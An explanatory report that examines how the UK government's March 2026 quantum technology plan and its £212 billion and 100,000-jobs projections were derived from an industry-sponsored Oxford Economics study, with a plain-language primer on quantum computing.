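# The UK's March 2026 quantum plan: the basis of the 100,000 jobs and £212 billion projections, and the programmes behind them

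## What the government announced in March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the UK government announced up to £2 billion for quantum technologies, with a plan to buy large quantum computers and put them to work in Britain by the early 2030s. Quantum technologies use the behaviour of single particles, such as atoms, electrons or photons (particles of light), to compute, measure or communicate. The best known is the quantum computer, which could solve some problems far faster than any ordinary computer but so far exists mainly as a research prototype.

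Ministers backed the plan with two projections. They said that over two decades quantum technology could bring the UK an economic gain of £212 billion and more than 100,000 jobs. Both figures come from "Ensuring that the UK can capture the benefits of quantum computing", a February 2025 report by the consultancy Oxford Economics. The report was commissioned by IBM and the British company Oxford Quantum Circuits, which both build quantum computers.

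### The documents and the money

Four government documents are dated the day of the announcement. The Treasury published a news story, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, a few hours before Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, gave the Mais lecture on economic policy at Bayes Business School in London. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a longer press release, *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*. Liz Kendall, who ran that department, made a written statement to Parliament (Kendall, 2026). The text of the lecture is online as *Mais Lecture 2026* (Reeves, 2026).

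The Treasury led its announcement with a "record £2.5 billion" for AI and quantum. Of this, £2 billion is for quantum and £500 million is for Sovereign AI, a fund that offers British AI companies finance, computing power and other help. The projections of 100,000 jobs and £212 billion apply only to quantum. Reeves also promised that the UK would adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

The Treasury gave the total as £2 billion, while the science department and Kendall both wrote "up to" £2 billion, which is more exact. Up to £1 billion is for buying large machines through a programme called ProQure, which first pays companies to build prototypes. How much of that the government spends will depend on what those companies can make. The rest, a little over £1 billion across four years, is for research, skills and facilities. The Treasury put public support for the UK's national quantum programme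 since it began in 2014 at more than £1 billion.

The claims to be first also vary. The headline of the science department's release describes the UK as the "first country in the world to roll out Quantum computers at scale". The text beneath it says only that the UK is the first country to commit to an advance purchase of large machines, for delivery by the early 2030s. No country has yet rolled out quantum computers at scale. Kendall told Parliament only that the UK could be "one of the first countries" to benefit.

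### What the technologies are

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Physicists write a qubit's state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition. The probability of getting 0 is |α|² and the probability of getting 1 is |β|², so |α|² + |β|² = 1. Unlike a probability, an amplitude can be negative.

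The Treasury wrote that a quantum system "can explore dozens of potential answers at once", and on the same day the science department put the number in the thousands. Both descriptions draw on the fact that several qubits together have one amplitude for every pattern of 0s and 1s they could show. Two qubits have four patterns, ten have 1,024, and n have 2ⁿ. Neither department's number corresponds to anything in the hardware, since six qubits are enough for dozens of patterns and 100 qubits have about 10³⁰. The American firm Infleqtion has delivered a 100-qubit machine to the UK's National Quantum Computing Centre at Harwell in Oxfordshire.

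A quantum computer can put every candidate answer into superposition and run a calculation on all of them together, but a measurement at the end returns only one candidate. If the amplitudes are all equal, that candidate is random, which is no better than guessing. A quantum algorithm is useful only if it uses interference to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, as overlapping waves do.

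A search through four boxes, one of which holds a prize, shows how it works. Two qubits are enough to label the boxes.

1. The computer gives each box an amplitude of 1/2. A measurement now would find the prize one time in four.
2. A checking step flips the sign of the prize box, whose amplitude becomes −1/2. The odds have not moved, because the square of −1/2 is still 1/4.
3. The computer replaces each amplitude with twice the average of all four, minus the old value. The average is now 1/4, so each wrong box goes to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and the prize box to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

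A measurement now finds the prize every time, after a single check, while opening the boxes one by one could take three. The computer scientist Lov Grover published the method in 1996. On longer lists the computer has to repeat steps 2 and 3. For a million boxes it repeats them about 785 times, while an ordinary search needs about 500,000 checks on average. A machine that really tried every answer at once would need only one check for a list of any length, but mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do this kind of search in substantially fewer steps than Grover's.

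For some problems interference achieves much more, notably factoring large numbers (the basis of much current encryption) and simulating molecules. No known quantum method helps with most everyday computing. Kendall's description of quantum technologies as "vastly more powerful for specific tasks" reflected this better than the press releases did. The projected £212 billion economic gain depends on how many commercially important tasks turn out to be ones that quantum methods help with.

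Qubits are also fragile. Heat, vibration or stray electromagnetic fields disturb the amplitudes, and even on good machines about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. The most commercially promising algorithms need millions of operations or far more, so errors would build up on an unprotected machine long before it finished. Error correction deals with this by spreading the information of one dependable "logical" qubit over many physical ones, then repeatedly checking groups of them for disagreement without reading the information itself. An ordinary computer uses the pattern of disagreements to work out where an error has probably occurred, and compensates for it. A single logical qubit can take anything from dozens of physical qubits to more than a thousand, depending on the method and on how often the hardware fails, so the number of physical qubits is a poor guide to what a machine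 can do. Steve Brierley, who runs the British error-correction company Riverlane, called error correction "the pivotal technology" in his comment for the Treasury release.

The March package also covers two technologies that do not need a quantum computer. The first is quantum sensing. Atoms respond to very small changes in gravity, magnetic fields or motion, so instruments built around them can measure those changes precisely. As an example of quantum technology already at work, the science department cited University College London, where researchers are exploring wearable brain scanners for people with epilepsy. The Treasury mentioned navigation without satellites and the detection of gas leaks. The second technology, quantum networking, sends quantum states from place to place, usually as photons in optical fibre. An eavesdropper cannot measure the photons without disturbing them, so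 the people at either end can detect the intrusion. These networks could also join several small quantum computers into a larger one.

### How each document words the projections

The table compares the March wording with that of *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation*, which the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade released on 5 December 2026.

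| Document | Jobs | Economic value | Productivity | Period | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury release, March | "more than 100,000 UK jobs" | "£212 billion of economic impact" | – | "over the next two decades" | None |
| Science department release, March | "more than 100,000 jobs" | "£212 billion worth of economic impact"; also "£200 billion" | 7% | "next 2 decades"; "by 2045" for the £200 billion | "Estimates" |
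| Kendall's statement, March | "100,000 new jobs" | "up to £212 billion of gross value added" | "up to 7%" | "by 2045" | Oxford Economics |
| Reeves's lecture, March | – | – | – | – | – |
| Business department release, December | "around 100,000 new jobs" | "up to £212 billion" | 7% | "over the next two decades" | "Estimates" |

Kendall's version is the one to rely on. She alone named Oxford Economics, and hers is the only March text to put "up to" before the £212 billion, which makes it the top of a range rather than a forecast. She also tied the estimate to quantum *computers*. The two press releases of the same day attach the figures to "the Quantum revolution" or simply to "Quantum", so a reader could easily conclude that they include gains from sensing and networking. Oxford Economics was writing about computing, so the £212 billion is not a reason for the government to spend money on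 brain scanners or secure communications, though that money may be well spent.

The jobs figure is a minimum in the March press releases ("more than") and an approximation in December ("around"). The wording is tentative in all the documents ("could", "potentially" or "suggest"), except where the December release refers to "highly-skilled new jobs the technology is expected to deliver". Kendall told Parliament nothing equivalent to "highly-skilled" or "expected".

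The science department used two totals in one release, £200 billion near the top and £212 billion further down. It did not explain the difference, which is most likely due to rounding.

Gross value added (GVA) is the value of what an industry or economy produces, minus the goods and services used up in producing it. A bakery that sells £100,000 of bread and spends £40,000 on flour, power and packaging has a GVA of £60,000. The total GVA of all producers in the country is close to gross domestic product (GDP), which differs only by certain taxes and subsidies on products. Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Both March press releases use the phrase "economic impact", which has no fixed meaning.

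The phrase "£212 billion over the next two decades" seems to refer to the extra output of a single year, 2045, after the gain has built up, rather than a running total of about £10 billion a year. £212 billion is 7% of about £3 trillion, which is roughly what the whole UK economy now produces in a year. The science department's comparison with the combined annual GDP of Wales and Northern Ireland also fits this reading, and the Oxford Economics model, examined in the next section, confirms it.

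The other is the link between productivity and jobs. The science department said quantum could raise productivity by 7%, "creating more than 100,000 jobs in the process". Higher productivity does not create jobs by itself, because it means that the same number of people produce more or that fewer people produce the same amount. The jobs figure needs a separate argument, which Oxford Economics made.

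Neither projection appears in the published text of Reeves's Mais lecture. That text omits party-political passages, but the four marked cuts are in her remarks on past economic policy and energy prices, so they are unlikely to have contained the figures. She discussed quantum computing briefly, in the part of the speech on AI and innovation, and spoke only of buying machines. She said the government had promised to spend up to £1 billion on machines from whichever British firms are first to build them "at commercial scale". Accounts that attribute the projections to the lecture are quoting the press releases issued around it.

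### Who is now responsible

Neither minister who announced the package is still in government. Keir Starmer resigned as Prime Minister on 20 July 2026, and Andy Burnham took over the same day (Xinhua, *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet*, 2026). Reeves left the government, and John Healey, a former defence secretary, became Chancellor (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). Healey delivered his first Budget on 28 October (*Budget 2026 speech*, 2026).

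Kendall also left the government, Young reported that afternoon in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* (2026). The science minister, Patrick Vallance, quit too, citing personal reasons (Times Higher Education, *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister*, 2026). By the evening, Downing Street had confirmed that there would no longer be a separate science department, and Jonathan Reynolds had a combined business and science brief (Times Higher Education, *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed*, 2026).

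Burnham divided the old department's work among several others. The business department took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Reeves had presented quantum technology and the AI strategy as a single package in March, but different ministers are now responsible for them. Reynolds, as Business Secretary, is the cabinet minister in charge of quantum. Under him, Chris McDonald has been Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment since 21 July. His responsibilities include quantum and UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body that runs ProQure (*Chris McDonald MP*, 2025, since updated).

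The new ministers have kept the programme and both projections. In December, Reynolds's department announced more than £140 million for eleven companies in the first phase of ProQure. In the same release, it repeated the projections, again without naming Oxford Economics, and the line about exploring "dozens of possible solutions at once". It still said the gains would come "over the next two decades", although almost two of the twenty years between the Oxford Economics report and 2045 had passed.

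## How the £212 billion figure was calculated

The £212 billion is an estimate of how much more the UK would produce in 2045 alone if its industries used quantum computers. Nearly all of it would come from companies that use the machines, such as banks, consultancies and drug companies, rather than from those that build them. The estimate depends on when quantum computers become useful to business and how much they then help each industry, neither of which can be observed yet.

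### Who wrote the report and who paid for it

Andy Logan, who had spent 15 years as an economist at the Bank of England, and Emily Gladstone, a former government economist, worked on Oxford Economics' *Ensuring that the UK can capture the benefits of quantum computing* (2025). IBM and Oxford Quantum Circuits (OQC), which stand to gain if the government buys more quantum computers, sponsored the report. Its main message to ministers was that the sector needed more public support.

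Hannah Boardman, the science department's director for emerging technologies, opened the report's launch event, according to *Quantum Computing Could Add $264B to UK Economy* (Baker, 2025). She told the audience that officials needed "a better understanding of the specific opportunities" in quantum computing as they planned the next phase of the national programme.

### From a date to a sum in pounds

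The calculation starts from a date of commercial viability, meaning the year in which commercially valuable uses of quantum computing first appear in industry. Getting from that date to a sum in pounds takes three steps:

1. Estimate how fast each industry would grow with quantum computers and how fast without them. The gap, compounded over the years, is the industry's productivity gain.
2. Combine the industry gains into one for the whole economy. The usual way is to weight each gain by the size of the industry. If industry *i* produces a share sᵢ of national output and has a gain of gᵢ, the economy-wide gain is G = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … and so on through all the industries.
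3. Turn the percentage into pounds. If the workforce stays the same size, a 7% rise in output per worker means a 7% rise in output. The extra output is then G × Y, where Y is what the economy would have produced anyway.

Steps 2 and 3 describe the textbook method. Oxford Economics explains its own method in an appendix on pages 60 and 61 of the report, but the public summaries give only the results. The fullest summary is IBM's *Oxford Economics Report* (2025), a press release with figures for two scenarios.

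| Year | Viable by 2035: productivity gain | Viable by 2035: GDP equivalent | Viable by 2029: productivity gain | Viable by 2029: GDP equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1% | £23 billion | 5% | £95 billion |
| 2040 | 4% | £98 billion | 8% | £200 billion |
| 2045 | 7% | £212 billion | 8% | £239 billion |
| 2050 | 8% | £284 billion | 8% | £285 billion |

The government's £212 billion figure is the projection for 2045 in the more cautious of two scenarios, which assumes the technology becomes viable by 2035. The other scenario projects £239 billion for the same year.

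In both scenarios the gain levels off at about 8%, and Oxford Economics put it at up to 8.3% by 2055. Quantum computers would therefore raise the level of output once, over ten or fifteen years, but would not permanently raise the growth rate. This means the case for starting early rests almost entirely on extra output in the 2030s and early 2040s. If quantum computers become viable in 2029 instead of 2035, output is £102 billion higher in 2040, £27 billion higher in 2045 and only £1 billion higher in 2050.

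### The £11 billion that ministers quoted first

In June 2025, the UK Government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* used the same report to put quantum computing's contribution to GDP at £2.3 billion by 2034 and £11 billion by 2045. The March 2026 figure for 2045 is 19 times as large.

The £11 billion is the value of the quantum computing industry and the activity it supports elsewhere, while the £212 billion is the gain to the industries that use quantum computers. IBM put the quantum computing industry's direct contribution at £135 million in 2023 and between £1.7 billion and £3.8 billion by 2045, so most of the £11 billion must come from suppliers and from the spending of people who work in the industry and its supply chain. The jobs projection belongs with the £11 billion, although the March press releases paired it with the £212 billion.

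Even at the top of IBM's range, the output of quantum computer makers would be less than 2% of the headline gain. Most of the projected benefit would therefore depend on British firms using quantum computers well, wherever they are made.

### One year's output or twenty years'

The £212 billion is a yearly amount, although the Treasury's phrase "£212 billion of economic impact over the next two decades" sounds like a running total, and Business News Wales' *UK 'Will Win the AI Adoption Race,' Chancellor Says* repeated it in almost the same words. The 2029 scenario confirms this. Its productivity gain stays at 8% between 2045 and 2050, while the sum rises from £239 billion to £285 billion. If these were running totals, quantum computers would have added £46 billion over those five years, or about £9 billion a year, but 8% of the UK's 2023 GDP is £218 billion a year. Oxford Economics' *Quantum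 Computing could boost UK productivity and GDP growth* (2025) also describes the 7% gain as "equivalent to an addition of up to £212 billion" to GDP, which is a yearly measure.

Oxford Economics did not include a running total in its summaries. Drawing straight lines between its figures for 2035, 2040 and 2045 gives a rough total of £1.2 trillion from 2035 to 2045 inclusive if quantum computing becomes viable by 2035, and about £2 trillion if it becomes viable by 2029. These sums are illustrations, not results from the model, and they do not adjust for money in 2045 being worth less to people now than money today. By the first estimate, reading the £212 billion as a 20-year total understates the projection nearly sixfold.

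The science department's *UK's "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs* compares the projected £212 billion gain with the GDP of Wales and Northern Ireland. GDP is the right kind of measure to use, but the gain is 36% larger than the two economies combined. The Office for National Statistics' *Regional economic activity by gross domestic product, UK* (2025) puts 2023 GDP at £92.8 billion in Wales and £63.3 billion in Northern Ireland, a total of £156 billion. Scotland, at £204 billion, would have been a closer match. The 2026 edition reports real growth in 2024 of only 0.5% in Wales and 0.7% in Northern Ireland, which is too little to close the gap.

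IBM also expressed the gain as about £7,500 per household. That implies 28 million households, roughly the number in the UK now, so the figure divides a 2045 gain among today's households.

### Which industries produce the gain

The industry figures below assume viability by 2035. They come from IBM, and the growth rates are yearly averages.

| Industry | Growth without quantum computers | Growth with them | Productivity gain by 2055 |
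|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 3.0% | 4.5% | 54% |
| Electrical manufacturing | 0.7% | 2.1% | 54% |
| Oil and gas | 6.6% | 7.9% | 46% |
| Defence | 4.0% | 4.9% | 33% |
| Business services | 2.8% | 3.8% | 32% |
| Chemical products | 3.8% | 4.6% | 26% |
| Transport | 3.1% | 3.8% | 26% |
| Financial services | 4.0% | 4.7% | 24% |
| Agriculture | 2.9% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Whole economy | – | – | 8% |

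In pharmaceuticals, a small difference in growth becomes a large gain over 30 years. If the industry produced 100 units in 2025 and grew at 3.0% a year, it would produce 243 units after 30 years. At 4.5% it would produce 375, or 54% more. But quantum computers are not useful until about 2035, so nearly all the extra growth has to happen in the last 20 years. To make the same gain in that time, the industry would need to grow by about 2.2 percentage points a year more than it otherwise would, rather than 1.5.

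The biggest percentages belong to small industries. In the UK's national accounts, pharmaceuticals make up less than 1% of output, and electrical manufacturing is smaller still. Professional and administrative services together make up about 13%, and finance about 9%. Multiplying those shares by the gains in the table gives a rough idea of where the economy-wide 8% comes from:

- Business services contribute about 4 percentage points (13% × 32%).
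- Finance contributes about 2 points (9% × 24%).
- Transport contributes about 1 point (just under 4% × 26%).
- Pharmaceuticals contribute about 0.4 points.

Adding the smaller industries brings the total to between 8% and 9%, close to the published 8.3%. The shares will change over 30 years, and Oxford Economics may define business services differently. But the match suggests that step 2 worked roughly as described, and that retail, construction, health and education, which are missing from the table, add little to the total.

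About half of the projected gain therefore depends on business services. The category normally covers law, accountancy, consultancy, engineering, scientific research, recruitment, cleaning and security. Engineering and research companies could plausibly use a quantum computer, mainly to simulate materials and molecules. It is much harder to see how one would help an accountant or a cleaning company, because most of their computing is routine. If the gain in business services were 16% instead of 32%, the economy-wide figure would fall from about 8% to about 6%. Halving the gain in pharmaceuticals would lower it by only about 0.2 percentage points. Most of the projected gain comes from office work, although the government's publicity features new medicines prominently.

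The published versions also differ in places. OQC's *Oxford Economics Report* (2025), the same press release on the other sponsor's website, lists transport growth as 4.6% with quantum computers and 3.8% without. Those are the same rates as for chemical products, so someone may have copied the wrong row. However, OQC's rates compound to the published 26%, while IBM's give about 22% and reach 26% only if the rounding error is large. The discrepancy has little effect on the total.

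Both copies date the gains in pharmaceuticals and defence to 2050 in their opening bullet points and to 2055 in the table. The arithmetic supports 2055, because 25 years of growth at the published rates would raise pharmaceutical output by only 44%. IBM said the 7% gain equals three extra weeks of work a year, but Oxford Economics said this of the 8% gain. A full-time UK employee who takes the legal minimum holiday works about 46 weeks a year, so three weeks is closer to the 7% gain (3.2 weeks) than to the 8% gain (3.7 weeks).

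### What the public figures leave open

The summaries do not explain how the economists estimated the industry gains. The 32% for business services could come from case studies, expert interviews, the history of earlier technologies or judgement alone, and these differ greatly in reliability. The summaries also do not state how much AI the economists assumed in growth "without quantum computers". Companies already use AI on ordinary computers to look for drugs, design materials and plan deliveries. Only gains beyond those from AI can be attributed to quantum computers, and better AI could reduce them.

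It is also unclear whether the £212 billion is before or after the costs of using quantum computers. Firms will have to pay for computing time, software and specialist staff, and reorganise some of their work around the machines. Gross value added excludes the cost of bought-in services, so a British bank renting time on an American machine would have to subtract the bill from its gain.

It is also unclear which year's prices the £212 billion is in. If it is in 2045 prices and inflation averages 2%, it is worth about £143 billion in 2025 money. The published numbers do not settle the question. Dividing each sum in the 2029 scenario by its percentage gives the implied size of the economy: £1.9 trillion in 2035, £2.5 trillion in 2040, £3.0 trillion in 2045 and £3.6 trillion in 2050. In today's prices, the 2045 figure is plausible, if a little low, but the 2035 figure is too low to be plausible,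 because UK GDP was already £2.7 trillion in 2023 and rounding could raise the 2035 figure to £2.1 trillion at most.

The implied economy then grows by more than 3% a year until 2050, about twice the real growth rate of the past decade. Growth that fast would normally include inflation, but if it does, the starting point should be far higher. The sums are therefore not simply the published percentages multiplied by a normal forecast of UK GDP. They may leave out some industries or lag behind the productivity gains.

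The growth rates raise a similar doubt. Without quantum computers, oil and gas would grow by 6.6% a year and reach nearly seven times its present size by 2055. The ONS category that includes North Sea extraction shrank by 12% in 2023, though it also covers embassies and armed forces abroad.

The 7% figure could still be right, and it is a better guide to the projection than £212 billion, which looks more exact than it is.

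### Other estimates

PwC's *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK* (2025), published two months later, gave a much lower estimate. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, commissioned the study. PwC estimated that all quantum technologies, including sensors, would add £2.1 billion to GDP by 2035, or 0.08%, with a range of 0.03% to 0.11%. For the same year, Oxford Economics estimated £23 billion or £95 billion from quantum computing alone, 11 or 45 times as much.

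Most of the difference comes from the methods. In summer 2023 PwC interviewed 504 managers about how much their firms planned to spend on 15 technologies over the next five years. Its economists scaled the answers up to the whole economy and assumed that slower firms would eventually copy the early adopters. They used earlier research to estimate how much this investment would raise productivity, then fed the results into a model of how industries trade with each other, so that cheaper manufacturing, for example, also cut costs for manufacturers' customers.

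That approach suits technologies that firms can already buy. Nobody could buy a commercially useful quantum computer in 2023, and five of the firms surveyed accounted for 81% of the spending on quantum. PwC warned that the "potential for future commercialisable use cases is not captured by our results", so its £2.1 billion figure is a poor guide to 2045.

PwC's forecast that British firms would invest about £1.7 billion in quantum technologies between 2023 and 2028 is a useful check on the 2029 scenario. A gain of £95 billion a year by 2035 would require thousands of firms to go from almost no use to routine use within six years.

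PwC expected all 15 technologies together, including AI, to add £223 billion by 2035. Oxford Economics projected nearly as much from quantum computing alone by 2045. PwC's survey predates much of the business use of generative AI, so its total may be too low.

If quantum computing becomes viable by 2035, the projected gain rises from 1% to 7% over the following decade, which adds about 0.6% a year to productivity. This rate can also be compared with estimates PwC collected for earlier technologies that changed whole economies. Steam engines added 0.1% a year to British productivity between 1760 and 1800, 0.35% between 1800 and 1830, and 0.8% between 1831 and 1860. Information and communications technology added 0.77% a year in Britain between 1996 and 2001.

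Oxford Economics was therefore projecting an effect almost as strong as that of computers and the internet at their height, and much sooner after the technology's first commercial use. J. Lyons, a British catering company, ran the first business program on its own computer in 1951, about 45 years before that boom. Quantum computers could spread faster because customers can rent them over the internet instead of buying them. But they have a much narrower range of known uses than the earlier technologies, which were useful in almost every workplace.

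Some other estimates are closer to those of Oxford Economics, or higher. The Department for Transport published Resonance's *Potential Socio-Economic Impacts of Quantum Technologies in UK Transport*, but said the findings were the authors' own. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Technologies Could Have £8 Billion of Impact on UK Transport* (2024) gives the top estimate, £8 billion, for 2035, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *Preparing the Workforce for Quantum Sensing in Transport* gives a range of £4 billion to £8 billion. If £8 billion is a yearly amount, it is nearly a tenth of what the transport industry now produces, while Oxford Economics's later scenario projected a gain of only 1% across the economy in 2035. But the transport study counts sensing and communications as well as computing, so the two do not measure the same thing.

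A worldwide figure gives a closer match. *A New National Purpose* (Mökander, Ward-Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a Tony Blair Institute paper, quotes an estimate that quantum computing could add more than $1 trillion by 2035 in the car, chemical, finance and life sciences industries. The UK produces about 3% of the world's output, so a proportional share would be around £24 billion. That is almost the same as the £23 billion in the later scenario and a quarter of the £95 billion in the earlier one. This comparison also assumes that the $1 trillion is a yearly sum, which the wording leaves unclear.

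These comparisons make the later scenario look optimistic but not absurd for 2035, and they support the earlier scenario much less. The government quotes the steep rise to 7% by 2045, which has the least outside support.

### How far to trust a commissioned estimate

There is a reasonable case for commissioned work of this kind, because government statisticians cannot measure the effect of a technology that industry does not yet use. Any estimate has to rest on assumptions, and the companies that build the machines know more than most about what the machines might do. Oxford Economics is a professional forecaster with a reputation to protect. It published separate scenarios and put "up to" in front of its headline numbers. PwC's study, also commissioned, used a more cautious method that left out the uses that might matter most.

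Scientific Computing World's *Ensuring that the UK can capture the benefits of quantum computing* defended the analysis as "built on established modelling principles". That is probably true of how the calculation combines its inputs, but it isn't evidence that the inputs are right. Weighting industries by size is sound practice whether business services gain 32% or 2%. The same article quoted praise from James Palles-Dimmock, who runs the quantum computer company Quantum Motion and went on to argue for public funding and government purchases. His endorsement shows that the industry found the report useful, but it does not make the numbers more likely to be right.

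The choice of scenarios is a more serious problem than who sponsored the work. Oxford Economics produced pessimistic, general and optimistic projections of the quantum industry's future size. The gains to users are far larger, but the public results for them cover only scenarios in which quantum computing becomes viable, either by 2029 or by 2035. No published scenario has useful machines arriving in 2045, or arriving on time but helping only chemists and materials scientists.

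Oxford Economics has since used a similar approach in a study commissioned by Mid Sussex District Council. *Economic benefits quantum computing can bring to Sussex and Greater Brighton* (2026) projected that widespread adoption of quantum technologies could raise the area's productivity by around 8% by 2050, the same as the national figure. An area with a different mix of industries would normally have a different gain, so the economists may have applied the national percentage locally, although rounding could also hide a difference. Mid Sussex District Council (2026) called the study "independent analysis" when it welcomed the government's March announcement.

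The national projection tends to lose its qualifications when other people repeat it. Oxford Economics wrote that quantum computing "could" raise productivity by "up to" 7%. Nine months later, Mökander and colleagues wrote that the technology "is expected to deliver" 7%. Their wording presents the top of a range, in a scenario where the technology works, as a central forecast. If the 2035 scenario had an even chance of coming true, and there were no gain by 2045 otherwise, the average outcome would be £106 billion, half the projection.

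## How the 100,000 jobs figure was calculated

The claim that quantum technology could create more than 100,000 UK jobs probably rests on the most optimistic of three scenarios in the Oxford Economics report. In that scenario the quantum computing sector supports 126,100 jobs in 2045, but only about 30,000 of them are in the sector itself. The other 96,000 are at its suppliers, or at the shops, restaurants and other businesses where workers in the sector and its supply chain spend their wages.

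### Where the figure comes from

IBM published the job totals for this scenario: 5,100 in 2023, 26,900 in 2034, 126,100 in 2045 and 148,100 in 2055. Kendall attributed her figure of "100,000 new jobs" to Oxford Economics and gave the date as 2045, so officials probably rounded 126,100 down. But the government has not published its working, and officials may have used the middle scenario, for which IBM gave no job total. The 126,100 also includes the 5,100 jobs that existed in 2023, so not all of the jobs would be new.

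The jobs projection is based only on the quantum computing sector, whereas the £212 billion includes the industries that use quantum computers. The economists estimated how large the sector would become (between £1.7 billion and £3.8 billion of GVA in 2045) and how many jobs that would support. If a bank used a quantum computer to do the same work with fewer staff, productivity would rise, but the projection of 126,100 jobs would not account for the jobs lost.

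Others have conflated the two. The Quantum Insider's *'History Won't Forgive Us' if We Fall Behind on Quantum Computing*, an article on a call to action by Tony Blair and William Hague, credits "widespread quantum adoption" with both the 7% productivity gain and more than 126,000 jobs. QEPNT, a British research hub for quantum navigation and timing, does the same in *A New Quantum Purpose* (2025).

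If officials did reach 100,000 by rounding down 126,100, ministers have also combined figures from different kinds of scenario. The £212 billion comes from the more cautious of two scenarios, while the jobs figure would come from the most optimistic of three.

### How 30,000 jobs become 126,100

Economists sort the jobs that an industry supports into three groups. Direct jobs are in the industry itself, such as a physicist at a quantum computer company. Indirect jobs are in the supply chain, such as a technician at the firm that makes the refrigerators for cooling the company's chips. Induced jobs come from household spending, as when the physicist and the technician eat out and a restaurant hires another waiter. The employment multiplier is the total number of jobs in all three groups divided by the number of direct jobs.

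IBM gave a multiplier of 4.2 for 2055, which means there are another 32 jobs elsewhere for every 10 in the sector. The sector's share of the total is 1 ÷ 4.2, or 24%. Applying that share to the 2045 total gives about 30,300 jobs in the sector and 95,800 elsewhere.

Economists usually estimate a multiplier by adding up the initial spending and the further spending it leads to. If every £1 of spending leads to another 50p of spending in the UK, then 25p, then 12.5p and so on, the total comes to £2. Cerruti and Pepin-Hall (2026) explain in *Demand-side multipliers, policy appraisal, the UK's Government Green Book and transformational projects* that economists do this for many industries at once with input-output tables, in which the Office for National Statistics records how much each industry buys from the others.

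A multiplier of 4.2 is high. CBI Economics' *What's the value of the quantum economy* estimated that quantum companies supported 20,000 full-time jobs, 9,000 of them direct, which is a multiplier of 2.2. At that rate, 30,300 direct jobs would support only about 67,000 in total. But CBI Economics counted 574 companies, including makers of components and materials, and Oxford Economics may have treated many such firms as suppliers. Counting a supplier as part of the sector makes its jobs direct instead of indirect, which lowers the multiplier without changing the total number of jobs.

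The ratio of total jobs supported to jobs in the quantum sector also depends on output per worker. IBM put GVA per worker at £128,020 in the quantum sector and £61,900 in the economy as a whole. The sector therefore needs fewer workers than its suppliers and local shops to produce £1 million of GVA. If the £11 billion that ministers quoted in 2025 comes from the same optimistic scenario, the total GVA supported is 2.9 times the sector's own GVA, while the total jobs supported are 4.2 times the sector's own jobs.

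### The scenarios without published job totals

IBM published no job totals for the pessimistic and middle scenarios, but we can estimate the pessimistic total from its other figures. Dividing the sector's GVA by £128,020 gives the number of direct jobs, and multiplying that by 4.2 gives the total. For the optimistic scenario, this method gives 125,000 jobs in 2045 and 148,000 in 2055, almost exactly the published numbers.

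| Year | Optimistic scenario: total jobs (published) | Optimistic scenario: direct jobs (estimate) | Pessimistic scenario: total jobs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,100 | 1,100 | 5,100 |
| 2034 | 26,900 | 5,500 | – |
| 2045 | 126,100 | 30,000 | 56,000 |
| 2055 | 148,100 | 35,000 | 69,000 |

In the pessimistic scenario, the total does not reach 100,000 jobs even by 2055. To support 100,000 jobs in 2045, the sector would need a GVA of about £3 billion, nearly two-thirds of the way up the published range. A scenario halfway up the range would give about 90,000 jobs. IBM wrote "up to" 126,100, but the March press releases presented this upper limit as a minimum of "more than 100,000".

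The close match also suggests that Oxford Economics kept output per worker in the sector at its 2023 level for three decades. That is a strange assumption, because the industry expects to raise productivity in the rest of the economy. If output per worker in the sector and the businesses it supports grew by 1.5% a year, producing the same GVA in 2045 would take about 91,000 people instead of 126,100.

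### The size of the sector today

There is no reliable count of people who work in quantum technology in Britain. *The UK has thrown down the gauntlet on quantum*, a March 2026 article by the National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC), puts the workforce at about 3,000 across government, industry and academia. The figure covers sensing and communications as well as computing.

The best official source on quantum employment is *Engineering Biology, Quantum Technology and Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025), from DSIT, the former science department. It matched a list of companies to their tax records and found 76 small and medium-sized quantum companies with 1,680 employees in 2022–23. Another ten large companies had 34,220 employees, but some of these companies are conglomerates that mostly work outside quantum. The department was reviewing all its employee numbers because the tax authority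 had changed how it links payrolls to companies. IBM's figures imply that about 1,050 people worked in quantum computing alone in 2023, which is consistent with the tax data.

The two sources differ much more on output. IBM put the quantum computing industry's direct GVA at £135 million in 2023. DSIT covered all quantum technologies but left out large firms, and found only £10 million, because trading losses of about £90 million nearly cancelled out £100 million in wages. DSIT also doubted that GVA was a suitable measure for young companies that spend heavily on research. Still, Oxford Economics seems to have derived its job totals from GVA, and the two sources disagree on its starting level.

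To support 126,100 jobs by 2045, the sector and the activity around it would have to grow by about 16% a year from 2023, doubling roughly every five years. After 2045, growth would drop to 1.6% a year. The 30,000 direct jobs alone would be ten times the NQCC's count of people working in quantum now.

Growth of 16% a year is not unusual for a very small industry. The number of smaller quantum companies in the tax data rose from 50 to 76 in four years, or 11% a year, though the list leaves out companies that closed before 2024. Sustaining 16% growth for two decades is much harder. In the final year before 2045, the sector would have to add about 4,000 people, more than the whole quantum workforce today.

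### How many of the jobs would be highly skilled

In December the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade wrote of "100,000 highly-skilled new jobs". The Oxford Economics projection does not support this. Even if every direct job is highly skilled, direct jobs make up about 30,000 of the 126,100. Some supplier jobs would also be highly skilled, for example at companies that make lasers or vacuum equipment, but the supply chain also includes haulage, cleaning and office catering.

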